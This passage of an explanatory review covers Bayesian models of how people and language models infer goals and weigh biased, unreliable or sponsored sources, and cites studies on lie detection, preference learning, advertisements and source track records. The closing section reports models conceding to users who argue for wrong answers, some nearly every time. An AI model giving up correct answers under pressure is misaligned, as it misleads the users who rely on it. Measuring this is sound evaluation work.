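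Some evidence comes from games with real advice. In Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, pairs of players answered the same questions in turn, and one player could revise an answer after receiving information from the other. Competition encouraged dishonest advice and made players rely less on the advice they received. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the vigilance model as a standard for language models, reports that players moved 34% of the way towards deliberate advice and 37% of the way towards an answer they had secretly seen.

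### How well people detect lies

People are bad at telling whether a particular statement is a lie, which is a different task from knowing that someone has a motive to lie. In a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, more than 24,000 people judged correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. They correctly identified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

These figures imply that people judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies. The likelihood ratio of a "lie" judgment is therefore 47/39, or about 1.2, compared with 4 for a gushing sentence in the reviewer example. If one statement in five is a lie, an ordinary judge calling a statement a lie raises the probability that it is one only from 0.20 to 0.23.

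Many of the judges in the meta-analysis could see or hear the speaker, so it doesn't measure how well people detect lies from content alone. Much of the classic research studied cues such as facial expressions and pauses, which Oey and colleagues describe as weak and unreliable, although people rely on them too much. They also criticise this research for ignoring how a lie's content relates to what the listener knows about the world and about the speaker's reasoning. A buyer who knows about a seller's commission may therefore do better than 54%, though a reader with only an isolated statement may not.

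Levine's 2014 truth-default theory explains why people get by despite being poor at spotting lies. It holds that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be a lie, and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to deceive or a conflict with known facts. Because most communication is honest, this default is usually right. If 90% of statements are true, someone who believes everything is right 90% of the time, while judges with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found would be right about 60% of the time.

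A strong prior towards honesty would look similar to the default state in many situations, but the two differ when the evidence is slight. A Bayesian listener becomes a little more doubtful after each small clue, while a listener in the default state doesn't consider deception until a clue is strong enough to trigger suspicion. The credit card experiments can't distinguish between them, because telling participants about a referral bonus is itself a trigger.

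### Do people take shortcuts?

People may use simple rules that give similar answers to the Bayesian models. The rule about an alien's last move did almost as well as inverse planning in the first maze experiment, and motion cues predicted ratings of the student's beliefs as well as the full model did. A simple alternative to the vigilance model subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence. In the experiment with 626 people, this rule fitted slightly better than the Bayesian model on a measure that penalises extra parameters, and both explained about 32% of the variation in the ratings.

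The Bayesian model better predicted how the effect of a bonus shrinks when the speaker cares more. To separate the two explanations further, the researchers ran another experiment with 555 people, in which the speaker's reward was linked to the listener's. For example, the card company now split the referral bonus equally between the two. The simple rule predicts that a larger bonus will still reduce trust, while the Bayesian model predicts that it will increase trust, because what is good for the speaker is now good for the listener too.

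Participants trusted the advice more as the bonus grew. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average ratings in all three scenarios, while the subtraction rule's correlations were between −0.21 and −0.59. Adding the incentive instead of subtracting it would fit these results well but fail in the earlier experiment, so no single linear rule explains both.

People could still switch between rules depending on the situation. The researchers reply that switching would be useful only to the extent that it approximates the Bayesian answer. They are making a claim about what people compute, not how they compute it. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction in their food-truck study, and suggest that observers might alternate between estimating beliefs and estimating desires without considering every combination at once.

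This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any shortcut that works can count as an approximation. It also leaves open how far the skill extends to unfamiliar situations. Before rating the shared-bonus scenarios, participants answered a question about whether the speaker's reward would benefit them, received an explanation, and answered again. The researchers excluded the 83 people who still didn't understand. The remaining participants may have reasoned about the speaker's choices, or may simply have learned that a bonus was a good thing in this case.

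Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, describe limits in how people reason about random and deliberately misleading evidence. They had people guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues given by informants with different intentions. Assuming the informant is helpful lets people learn a lot from a few clues, but it can lead them to wrong conclusions when the informant isn't helping.

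A close match with a Bayesian model also doesn't mean that people update by the right amount. The researchers fitted parameters such as β to the participants' ratings, and a correlation can be high even if every rating is too cautious. In the commission example, the caring speaker's recommendation gives a probability of 0.84 when β_S is 2, 0.61 when it is 0.5, and more than 0.99 when it is 10. Judging whether a person or a language model has updated too much therefore requires measuring or assuming how reliably speakers act on their motives.

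## Behavioural tests of inferring goals and updating on evidence

Psychologists built the inverse-planning models to describe how people infer goals, but researchers can also use them to calculate what an ideal observer would conclude from a given set of actions. They can then give a language model the same evidence and measure how far its conclusions differ from the ideal observer's. Most of these tests involve goals that nobody is trying to hide.

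### Learning a traveller's preferences

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated travellers. In each of five rounds, a model saw three flights described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommended one and then learned which one the traveller preferred. Each traveller gave each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and always chose the flight with the highest weighted total. This gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible travellers, excluding the one whose weights are all 0.

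The researchers compared the models with an exact Bayesian assistant, which starts by treating all 624 travellers as equally likely. Because these travellers never act against their preferences, the assistant can use each choice to rule out everyone who would have chosen differently. The rest stay equally likely, and the assistant recommends the flight that is best on average for them.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
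|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the smallest models learned almost nothing. Llama 3 70B improved the most of the eight models tested and did better than people, but was still far below the Bayesian assistant. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds made much difference. Base models did no better than post-trained ones, so post-training doesn't explain the failure.

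The models did much better when 500 real people chose the flights, but they still didn't improve from round to round. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to the models' priors. Most people like cheap flights, so a model can often guess correctly without learning anything about the person it is serving. Researchers who score only accuracy could mistake these guesses for inferences about the person's preferences.

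The researchers then fine-tuned one version of each of three smaller models to predict the traveller's actual choices, and another to predict the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. For Gemma 2 9B, training on the traveller's choices raised final accuracy from 37% to 61%, while training on the assistant's recommendations raised it to 76%. The second version also did better at recommending hotels (66% against 53%) and at choosing real products in a simulated web shop (73% against 61%), though neither version was trained on those tasks.

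If prediction rewards Bayesian inference, as the theoretical argument holds, then training on the correct answers should, with enough data, lead to roughly the same recommendations as training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses. With ten short interactions per traveller, it didn't. A likely reason is that the correct answers in early rounds are a noisy training signal because they depend on preferences the model can't yet know, while the Bayesian guesses depend only on what the model has seen. Real text is more like the correct answers than the guesses, since authors write what suits their goals, not what an ideal reader would expect.

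*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, examined how the fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B fail. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct answers 69% of the time. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, which is correct because the order carries no information. When the Bayesian-trained version chose the wrong flight, it still gave the assistant's second choice far more probability than the assistant's third (52% against 17%). However, it was more decisive than the evidence warranted, and only part of its internal estimate of the traveller's preferences affected its recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that it is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

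### Motives in games

Games test something closer to judging someone's character, because a player's motive should show up in more than one situation. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had several recent models predict the moves of players driven by motives such as greed or risk aversion. The best models were nearly as accurate as people. But people predict moves by working out the player's motive, and the models' accuracy didn't improve over the rounds.

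The researchers then moved the same player to an inspection game, in which one side typically decides whether to cheat and the other whether to check. People could apply what they had learned about the player's motive there, but the models couldn't. As with the human travellers, the models seem to have started with a good idea of how people usually behave but learned little about the individual.

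*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) also used an inspection game, but had the models play it. Instructing a model to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own raised the average payoff of every model tested this way. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the opponent's moves better than chance, while DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did significantly worse than chance. A model's improved play after being told to predict its opponent is therefore poor evidence that it understood the opponent.

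### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Inferring a goal from an action requires an assumption about how reliably people act on their goals, which β expresses in the inverse-planning model. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this assumption in language models using nearly 10,000 choices between gambles. On the simplest definition, a perfectly rational player always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 and with people's choices at only 0.61. Its predictions of monkeys' choices were less rational and closer to what people chose.

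The researchers also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is available. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.97 when the model reasoned step by step, and at 0.65 when it didn't. With electric shocks in place of sweets, the correlation after reasoning was 0.87.

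The two results are compatible because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. GPT-4o agreed with human judges about what can be inferred from a choice, but both may infer too much. In the maze example, an observer who set β at 1 assigned probability 0.81 to the agent heading for exit A after seeing a detour. With β at 2, the same detour gives 0.97. If the agent's behaviour fits a β of 1, the second observer is overconfident. A ranking can't expose this error because it shows only which choices are stronger evidence, not how strong they are. With a text, the corresponding mistake would be to find a purpose in an author's careless choice of words.

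### Pairing a language model with an explicit planner

Some researchers have built hybrid systems that divide the work of inferring a goal between a language model and an ordinary program. *LAIP*, the system that Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, describe, follows these steps:

1. The language model writes a list of hypotheses about what a person wants, and each receives a prior probability.
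2. For each hypothesis separately, the language model estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action if the hypothesis were true.
3. The person acts, and a program updates the probability of each hypothesis with Bayes' rule.
4. The result becomes the prior for the next action.

In one test, a person looking for lunch sees that a Chinese restaurant is open. They walk on until they see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, then return to the Chinese one, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The table shows a worked example of a simplified version, with three hypotheses and invented likelihoods.

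| Order of preference | Prior | Likelihood of walking on to check the Japanese restaurant | Likelihood of then choosing Chinese | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Chinese, Mexican | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Japanese, Mexican, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Mexican | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The actual test used 20 hypotheses, so each started at 5%. The hybrid, with GPT-4o as its language model, gave the first order of preference a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2%, less than the 5% it had before the person moved, and 11.9% when told to think step by step. In a less artificial scenario, a colleague who likes Thai and Indian food eats plainer meals because she is ill or nothing else is available. GPT-4o alone gave 62% probability to explanations in which she liked plain or comforting food, and only 5% to her real preferences. The hybrid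 gave more weight to the circumstances and put her real preferences at 37%.

The hybrid's success shows that GPT-4o can reason forwards, from a goal to the actions that would serve it. It isn't evidence that GPT-4o computes a posterior by itself, because the program did that. Gelpí and colleagues also gave language models the priors and the table of likelihoods and asked them to calculate the posterior. GPT-4o did this about as well as the program, while several smaller models did much worse. So GPT-4o could perform each step when led through the process, but didn't combine the steps correctly when simply asked what the person wanted.

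*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer comparison. Its system uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn pictures and instructions into a formal description of a scene, including what the agent can see and do. A separate inference engine then works out which beliefs and desires best explain the agent's route. On the scenarios with the hungry student and the food trucks, the system's results correlated with people's judgements of the student's beliefs at 0.80 and of his desires at 0.75.

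The researchers then removed the engine and asked Gemini to answer from the same kind of formal description. The correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19, no better than Gemini's without the description. Misreading the pictures can't explain that drop, because the full system relied on Gemini's reading of them too. OpenAI's o3, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, reached 0.52 and 0.45 without the engine. In another task, about the effort of crossing different kinds of terrain, o3 matched people slightly better than the hybrid (0.80 against 0.75).

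The line between a language model and a hybrid is therefore less clear for reasoning models, which can list hypotheses and weigh them in their written reasoning. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents *thought-tracing*, a method that makes a model do this. The model writes four hypotheses about what a character is thinking and rates how likely the character's next action would be under each, on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The procedure then drops weak hypotheses and copies strong ones. The language model makes all the judgements, but the procedure determines when it makes them and how they are combined. Neither written reasoning nor thought-tracing shows whether a model that only predicts the next word maintains such hypotheses in its activations.

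### Altered theory-of-mind questions

Much of the debate about whether language models understand other minds concerns short stories from developmental psychology. In a typical story, a person finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model is asked what the person thinks is inside. Language models' scores on such questions rose quickly with each generation. But Gelpí and colleagues recount that in 2023 Ullman, and separately Shapira and colleagues, found that small changes to the stories could sharply reduce the share of correct answers. For instance, if the bag is transparent, the person can see the popcorn, so a model that has only learned the usual answer will get it wrong.

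Reasoning models made a related mistake. Kim and colleagues used reworded stories in which a character's belief was sometimes false and sometimes true. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. A model that expected every such story to contain a mistaken character would show this pattern. Letting the later o1 model reason more narrowed its gap, but it still scored 97% on false beliefs and 49% on true ones. GPT-4o scored 76% and 58% when told to reason step by step. Thought-tracing without that instruction raised these scores to 84.5% and 67.5%.

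These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what today's models can do, but they do show how to design a better test. A score on false-belief stories is of little use without matching stories in which the character is right. Likewise, a test of spotting dishonest reviewers needs honest reviews that look similar. The stories also test inferences about a character, whose beliefs the text largely spells out, rather than about the author.

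### Does learning from a prompt follow Bayes' rule?

Given a few examples of a task in its prompt, a language model can often continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this ability, called in-context learning, is implicit Bayesian inference. In their account, a hidden concept makes each training document coherent, and a model learns to infer that concept to predict the rest of the document. The examples in a prompt also share a hidden concept, so the model infers the task from them in the same way. An author's goal could be one such concept.

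Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this idea called the martingale property. It applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. For every possible outcome z and every number of steps k, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy

P(next outcome is z | data so far) = P(outcome k steps ahead is z | data so far)

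If a coin of unknown bias has landed heads once, the Bayesian rule (h + 1)/(n + 2), for h heads in n tosses, gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. A predictor can imagine the result of that toss and then predict the one after it. Imagined heads, with probability 2/3, would raise the prediction to 3/4, and imagined tails, with probability 1/3, would lower it to 1/2. The average is still 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Imagining a toss gives no information about the coin, so a predictor whose average changes is treating imagined results as evidence.

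The researchers gave language models 50 tosses of a simulated coin and had them generate many continuations. They checked whether the proportion of heads drifted, and whether the relation between two generated tosses depended on how far apart they were. Most models passed with continuations of 25 tosses, although GPT-4 often failed, and failures were more common with continuations of 100. Most models also failed clearly on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

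Another test measured whether the models became more certain at the right rate as they saw more tosses. GPT-3.5 was overconfident after a few tosses, and both it and Llama 2 7B then became more certain too slowly. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. They suggest that post-training may be partly responsible, since the largest GPT-3 model, which had no post-training, satisfied the property better than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

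Small errors would add up in long continuations. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss, it would go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss ones. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that the failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model's predictions can still be close to the Bayesian ones. For a fair coin, predicting heads with probability 0.52 instead of 0.50 adds only about 0.001 bits to the expected log loss per toss, or 0.12 bits over 100 tosses.

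Later work mostly tries to repair or exploit the property. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) reorders the examples in a prompt and filters out generated data that doesn't fit the Bayesian assumption. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a model's successive answers to a single question.

The test also has limited bearing on authors, because sentences, unlike coin tosses, have an order that matters, and a writer can change the subject or start quoting someone else. A Bayesian reader who thought that the source of the tosses might change halfway would also fail the test, without reasoning wrongly. For authors, the corresponding requirement is that a reader's expected estimate after the next sentence equals the current estimate. In the reviewer example, there is a 0.32 probability that the next sentence is gushing. A gushing sentence would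 raise the probability of "paid" to 0.5, and any other sentence would lower it to about 0.06, so the expected probability is still 0.2. An experimenter could check this by having a model continue a review many times and asking it about the reviewer after each continuation.

### Intent in ordinary text

People rarely give a model evidence in neat rounds, so other tests use ordinary requests and passages of writing. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, presented in 2026, assumes that a model that understands a request should give the same answer however the user words it, and a different answer if the user wants something else. The paper divides the variation in a model's answers into parts due to the user's intent, the wording and the model's uncertainty.

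Suppose a model estimates the walk to an airport terminal at 6 minutes for one wording of the question and 8 for another, and the security queue at 20 and 24 minutes. Ignoring the model's own uncertainty, the difference in intent between the two questions accounts for 96% of the variance and the wording for 4%. Among five Llama and Gemma models, intent usually accounted for more of the variance in the larger ones, but the gains were uneven, and larger models could be more sensitive to wording. A high share for intent shows that a model responds to the right differences between requests, but not that its answers are correct.

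*IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) combined 49 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions about why someone said or wrote something, such as why a scientist cited a paper. None of the 20 models tested scored above 60% on the full set of 12,909 questions. On a harder set of 470, the scores were below or close to the 15.2% expected from guessing.

| Respondent | F1 score on the harder set |
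|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.7% |
| Random guessing | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% |
| People (estimated) | 81.1% |

These figures probably understate the models' ability. Yin and colleagues drew the harder set from questions that every open-weight model had answered incorrectly on its first attempt, so questions with a wrong or ambiguous answer key were especially likely to be included. The human figure was estimated from scores and agreement between annotators in the original datasets, not measured on these 470 questions. The result for the full set is more informative, although some of those errors may also reflect how the datasets label intent. Fine-tuning on similar questions raised scores by more than 30 points and also improved performance in subject areas left out of the training.

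The benchmark covers intent broadly, but most of its sources contain little concealment. Twenty-one of its 49 datasets concern daily life, including many requests to book a flight or manage a bank account, where speakers have good reason to make their goals clear. Only six concern toxic speech, propaganda or disinformation, so a model could score well overall and still miss intentions that authors try to hide.

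## Behavioural tests of discounting biased and unreliable speakers

Wu and colleagues tested whether language models take into account that someone who recommends a product may be earning a commission. They judged the language models against the Bayesian model of advice with the benevolence weight λ. Their three experiments progressed from a simple game to real advertisements.

### Advice, spied answers and commissions

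The game came from Watson and Morgan's work with people. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate the difference between the number of blue circles and the number of yellow ones. One player gets easy pictures and the other gets hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, the player with the hard pictures sees either a number the other player sent as advice or that player's actual answer, secretly "spied". Only the advice could be dishonest.

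GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. Like people, they shifted their guesses less towards advice than towards spied answers, and shifted them further when the rewards favoured cooperation than when the players competed. When the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number in three of four cases, while people moved about a third of the way. This may be reasonable rather than gullible, because the models' first guesses were right only 18 to 44% of the time, compared with 55% for people, and a weak player has good reason to rely on a stronger one. The prompt also said whether the number was advice or spied, so the models didn't have to infer the other player's motive from the message.

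The second experiment reused the credit card, house and medicine scenarios from the human experiment, with the same 16 combinations of character and incentive. The language model rated the option after each recommendation. In separate conversations, it rated how much it trusted each character and how attractive each incentive was. Wu and colleagues put these ratings into the Bayesian model, then compared its predictions with the language model's ratings of the options.

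| Language model | Correlation with the Bayesian model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse than the four large models without built-in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's average combines two very different results, a correlation of 0.79 when the speaker was advising the model itself and −0.14 when the speaker had advised a user who then asked the model for help. The researchers also limited the reasoning models to 750 tokens of output, which may have cut some of their reasoning short. So this is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model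 less vigilant.

### What a high correlation shows

These correlations measure whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other, not whether it trusts the right people. In the earlier commission example, a recommended product is good with probability 0.84 if the speaker cares about the listener and 0.51 if the speaker is selfish. A language model that mistook a selfish speaker for a caring one would be consistent if it answered 0.84, even though the correct answer is 0.51. The agreement with people's ratings is somewhat reassuring, because the large models distrusted the same speakers that people did.

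A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the discount. For λ of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the Bayesian answers in that example are 0.84, 0.64 and 0.51. A model that answered 0.67, 0.57 and 0.505 would make only half the adjustment from 0.5, but its correlation with the Bayesian answers would still be exactly 1.

How Wu and colleagues asked the questions probably helped the models too. Each model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, with every speaker after the first introduced as a hypothetical alternative. Only the relationship and the incentive changed between questions, so it was obvious what the ratings should depend on. A model could do well by lowering its rating for strangers and for large bonuses. Wu and colleagues didn't give the models the shared-bonus scenarios, which had provided evidence that people weren't using a simple rule of this kind.

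### Real advertisements

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took the sponsored segments of 300 randomly chosen YouTube videos and removed the names of brands and products. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the benefit of the sponsorship to the channel, each in a separate conversation. The correlations between these ratings and the Bayesian model's predictions fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31, a significant improvement in eight of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Even at 0.31, the Bayesian model accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the ratings.

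The fit was generally better for short transcripts than long ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in a real advertisement distracts models from the speaker's motives. That may be so, but the experiment also differed from the previous one in other ways that would lower the correlation. Every speaker was now a paid sponsor, so trust and incentives probably varied much less than they had between a partner who earned nothing and a stranger who earned $1,000. The researchers asked each question once instead of averaging over many answers as before, and the models no longer saw the speakers side by side.

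A model that distrusted all 300 advertisements equally would also get a correlation near zero, so this result doesn't mean that the models believed the advertisements. To test whether they did, the researchers would need to compare ratings of the same product with and without the sponsorship, or compare the ratings with the products' real quality.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three experiments on current ones. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to language teaching but used the same generation of models.

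### Reliable outlets

A source can be unreliable without having a motive to mislead. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 newer models take a source's reliability into account. They asked each model questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in a given country and year. They then told the model that a real news outlet had given a particular figure, which was often wrong, and asked again. A model that takes reliability into account should change its answers more for reliable outlets.

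The size of the change was almost unrelated to the outlet's reliability or popularity. Its rank correlation with reliability, according to a composite of published ratings, was about 0.03, and its correlation with popularity was 0.07.

The researchers also prompted models to rate the outlet's reliability before answering again. This raised the correlation between the change in a model's answer and the outlet's real reliability to 0.089. The change had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, which had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. The models' ratings were therefore somewhat accurate and partly influenced their answers, but the errors at the two stages left little connection between an outlet's real reliability and the final answer. The 0.46 may also overstate the ratings' influence, because the models rated each outlet after seeing its claim, and an implausible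 figure could have lowered both the rating and the change in the answer.

Newer and larger models were better at moving towards accurate claims and ignoring inaccurate ones, but no better at distinguishing the outlets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 0.22 for truth and 0.03 for sources, compared with 0.08 and 0.06 for GPT-4o. A model that knows more facts can reject more false claims without considering who made them. The researchers had attached the figures to outlets at random, so considering the outlet would not have helped a model that could check a figure for itself.

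### Track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, put each source's record in the prompt, so the models did not need to know anything about real outlets. Two sources disagree about a fact, such as where an item is. Seven of one source's last eight reports were correct, compared with four of the other's. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim it supported. They then swapped the two records and asked again.

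If the records reflect the sources' true accuracy and the sources are independent, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the more accurate one. A reader with no other evidence should therefore always side with it, and swapping the records should always change the reader's answer.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records on the choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
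| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

All six models could identify who was more reliable, but only GPT-6 Sol consistently used that information. Laubrock found the same gap between having information and using it in the hotel reviews. Prompts can narrow this gap. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the swap from 1 point to 26, and adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64.

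Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models treat copies as independent evidence. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by about 6 points when a second person passed on the same original observation, and by a further 59 points when the second person relied on a separate observation. The model thus gave the repeated observation little extra weight, which is roughly how a reader should treat it.

Older open models handled repeated claims less well. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 of them conflicting facts about fictional people and places, attributed to invented sources. Most of the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Printing a social media user's claim twice reversed that preference, shifting the average answer by about 30 percentage points. Naming two users who agreed, without printing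 the claim again, shifted it by only 6 points.

The order of preference resembles common human assumptions about who is credible, and Schuster and colleagues don't present it as the right one. The sources had no history and no stake in the facts, so the experiment tests stereotypes about types of source rather than judgements about a particular author.

### Expertise and the appearance of expertise

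A speaker's good record in one subject is weak evidence of their reliability in another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested whether models limit their trust accordingly, using two villagers who forecast a river's level. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each then endorsed explanations of local events, such as nearby goat pens or spirits of the burial ground as the cause of a recurring fever.

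All six models trusted the better forecaster more about the river. Five of them also scored natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher out of 100 when the better forecaster endorsed them, but scored spiritual explanations at most 6 points higher. This was partly because the models considered spirits so unlikely that no endorsement could help much. Guan therefore had the models answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist. The difference remained large in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B.

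In another of Guan's experiments, people found vague New Age statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader. Most models had the opposite preference, and most switched to the physicist when Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary. The models may just have been matching the words to the type of person who usually says them. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so it's hard to know how general the result is.

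Technical language can also give a source more influence than it deserves. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest and described a plausible study of 2,400 customers. In some versions, the study's 95% confidence interval was only 0.06 percentage points wide. A simple random sample of that size would give an interval about 3.5 points wide for a share near 75%.

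When Pradhan and Goley showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models nearly always spotted the problem. In the discussion, they mostly let it pass. Across three subjects, adding impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Pradhan and Goley also tried a prompt that listed the exact checks to make, and describe the result as blanket scepticism. That description seems too harsh for GPT-5.4. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenter, the checklist reduced its reliance on impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26, and on valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. For three of the other models, though, the checklist didn't reduce reliance on impossible statistics much.

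### Users who are right and users who are wrong

Users also try to change a model's mind directly. A model that gives way to every objection will accept falsehoods as readily as corrections, and one that never gives way can't be corrected. Counting how often a model gives way therefore doesn't show whether it can tell the difference. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty:

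d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of cases in which the model concedes to a user who is right, and F is the share in which it concedes to a user who is wrong. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. The sensitivity d′ measures how much more readily the model concedes to users who are right than to users who are wrong. The bias c measures its general reluctance to concede, and is negative for a model that concedes easily. Three invented models illustrate the difference between d′ and c.

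| Invented model | Concedes when the user is right | Concedes when the user is wrong | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Stubborn | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 1.24 |

The stubborn model resists false claims far better than the eager one, but it is no better at telling them from corrections.

Basta and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Ministral 3 (3, 8 and 14 billion parameters). They used questions on law, health, business, science, computing and mathematics, and kept only those to which a model repeatedly gave the same answer. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model's was right, and for the right answer if the model's was wrong. The user either simply disagreed, claimed expertise, kept repeating the answer or cited a textbook.

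The two GPT-6 models had a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8 and conceded to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek and the Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9 and conceded to a wrong user in 53 to 97% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of pressure. Llama conceded at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, which is too often to estimate its d′ reliably. It abandoned only 4% of its correct answers when the user just asked it to double-check, so its concessions weren't just due to uncertainty about its answers.

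When the user cited a textbook without saying what it contained, five of the seven models were more likely to concede than when the user simply disagreed. The citation also lowered d′ in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. Stronger wording generally made little difference, though the GPT-6 models conceded less often when the user claimed more.

### Rechecking the answer instead of judging the user

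The experiment can't show that a model can tell honest users from manipulative ones, even with a d′ of 1.5, because right and wrong users made the same statements apart from the proposed answer and the cited textbook. A claim to be a specialist was equally common in both groups, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and it gave no evidence about which group a user belonged to.

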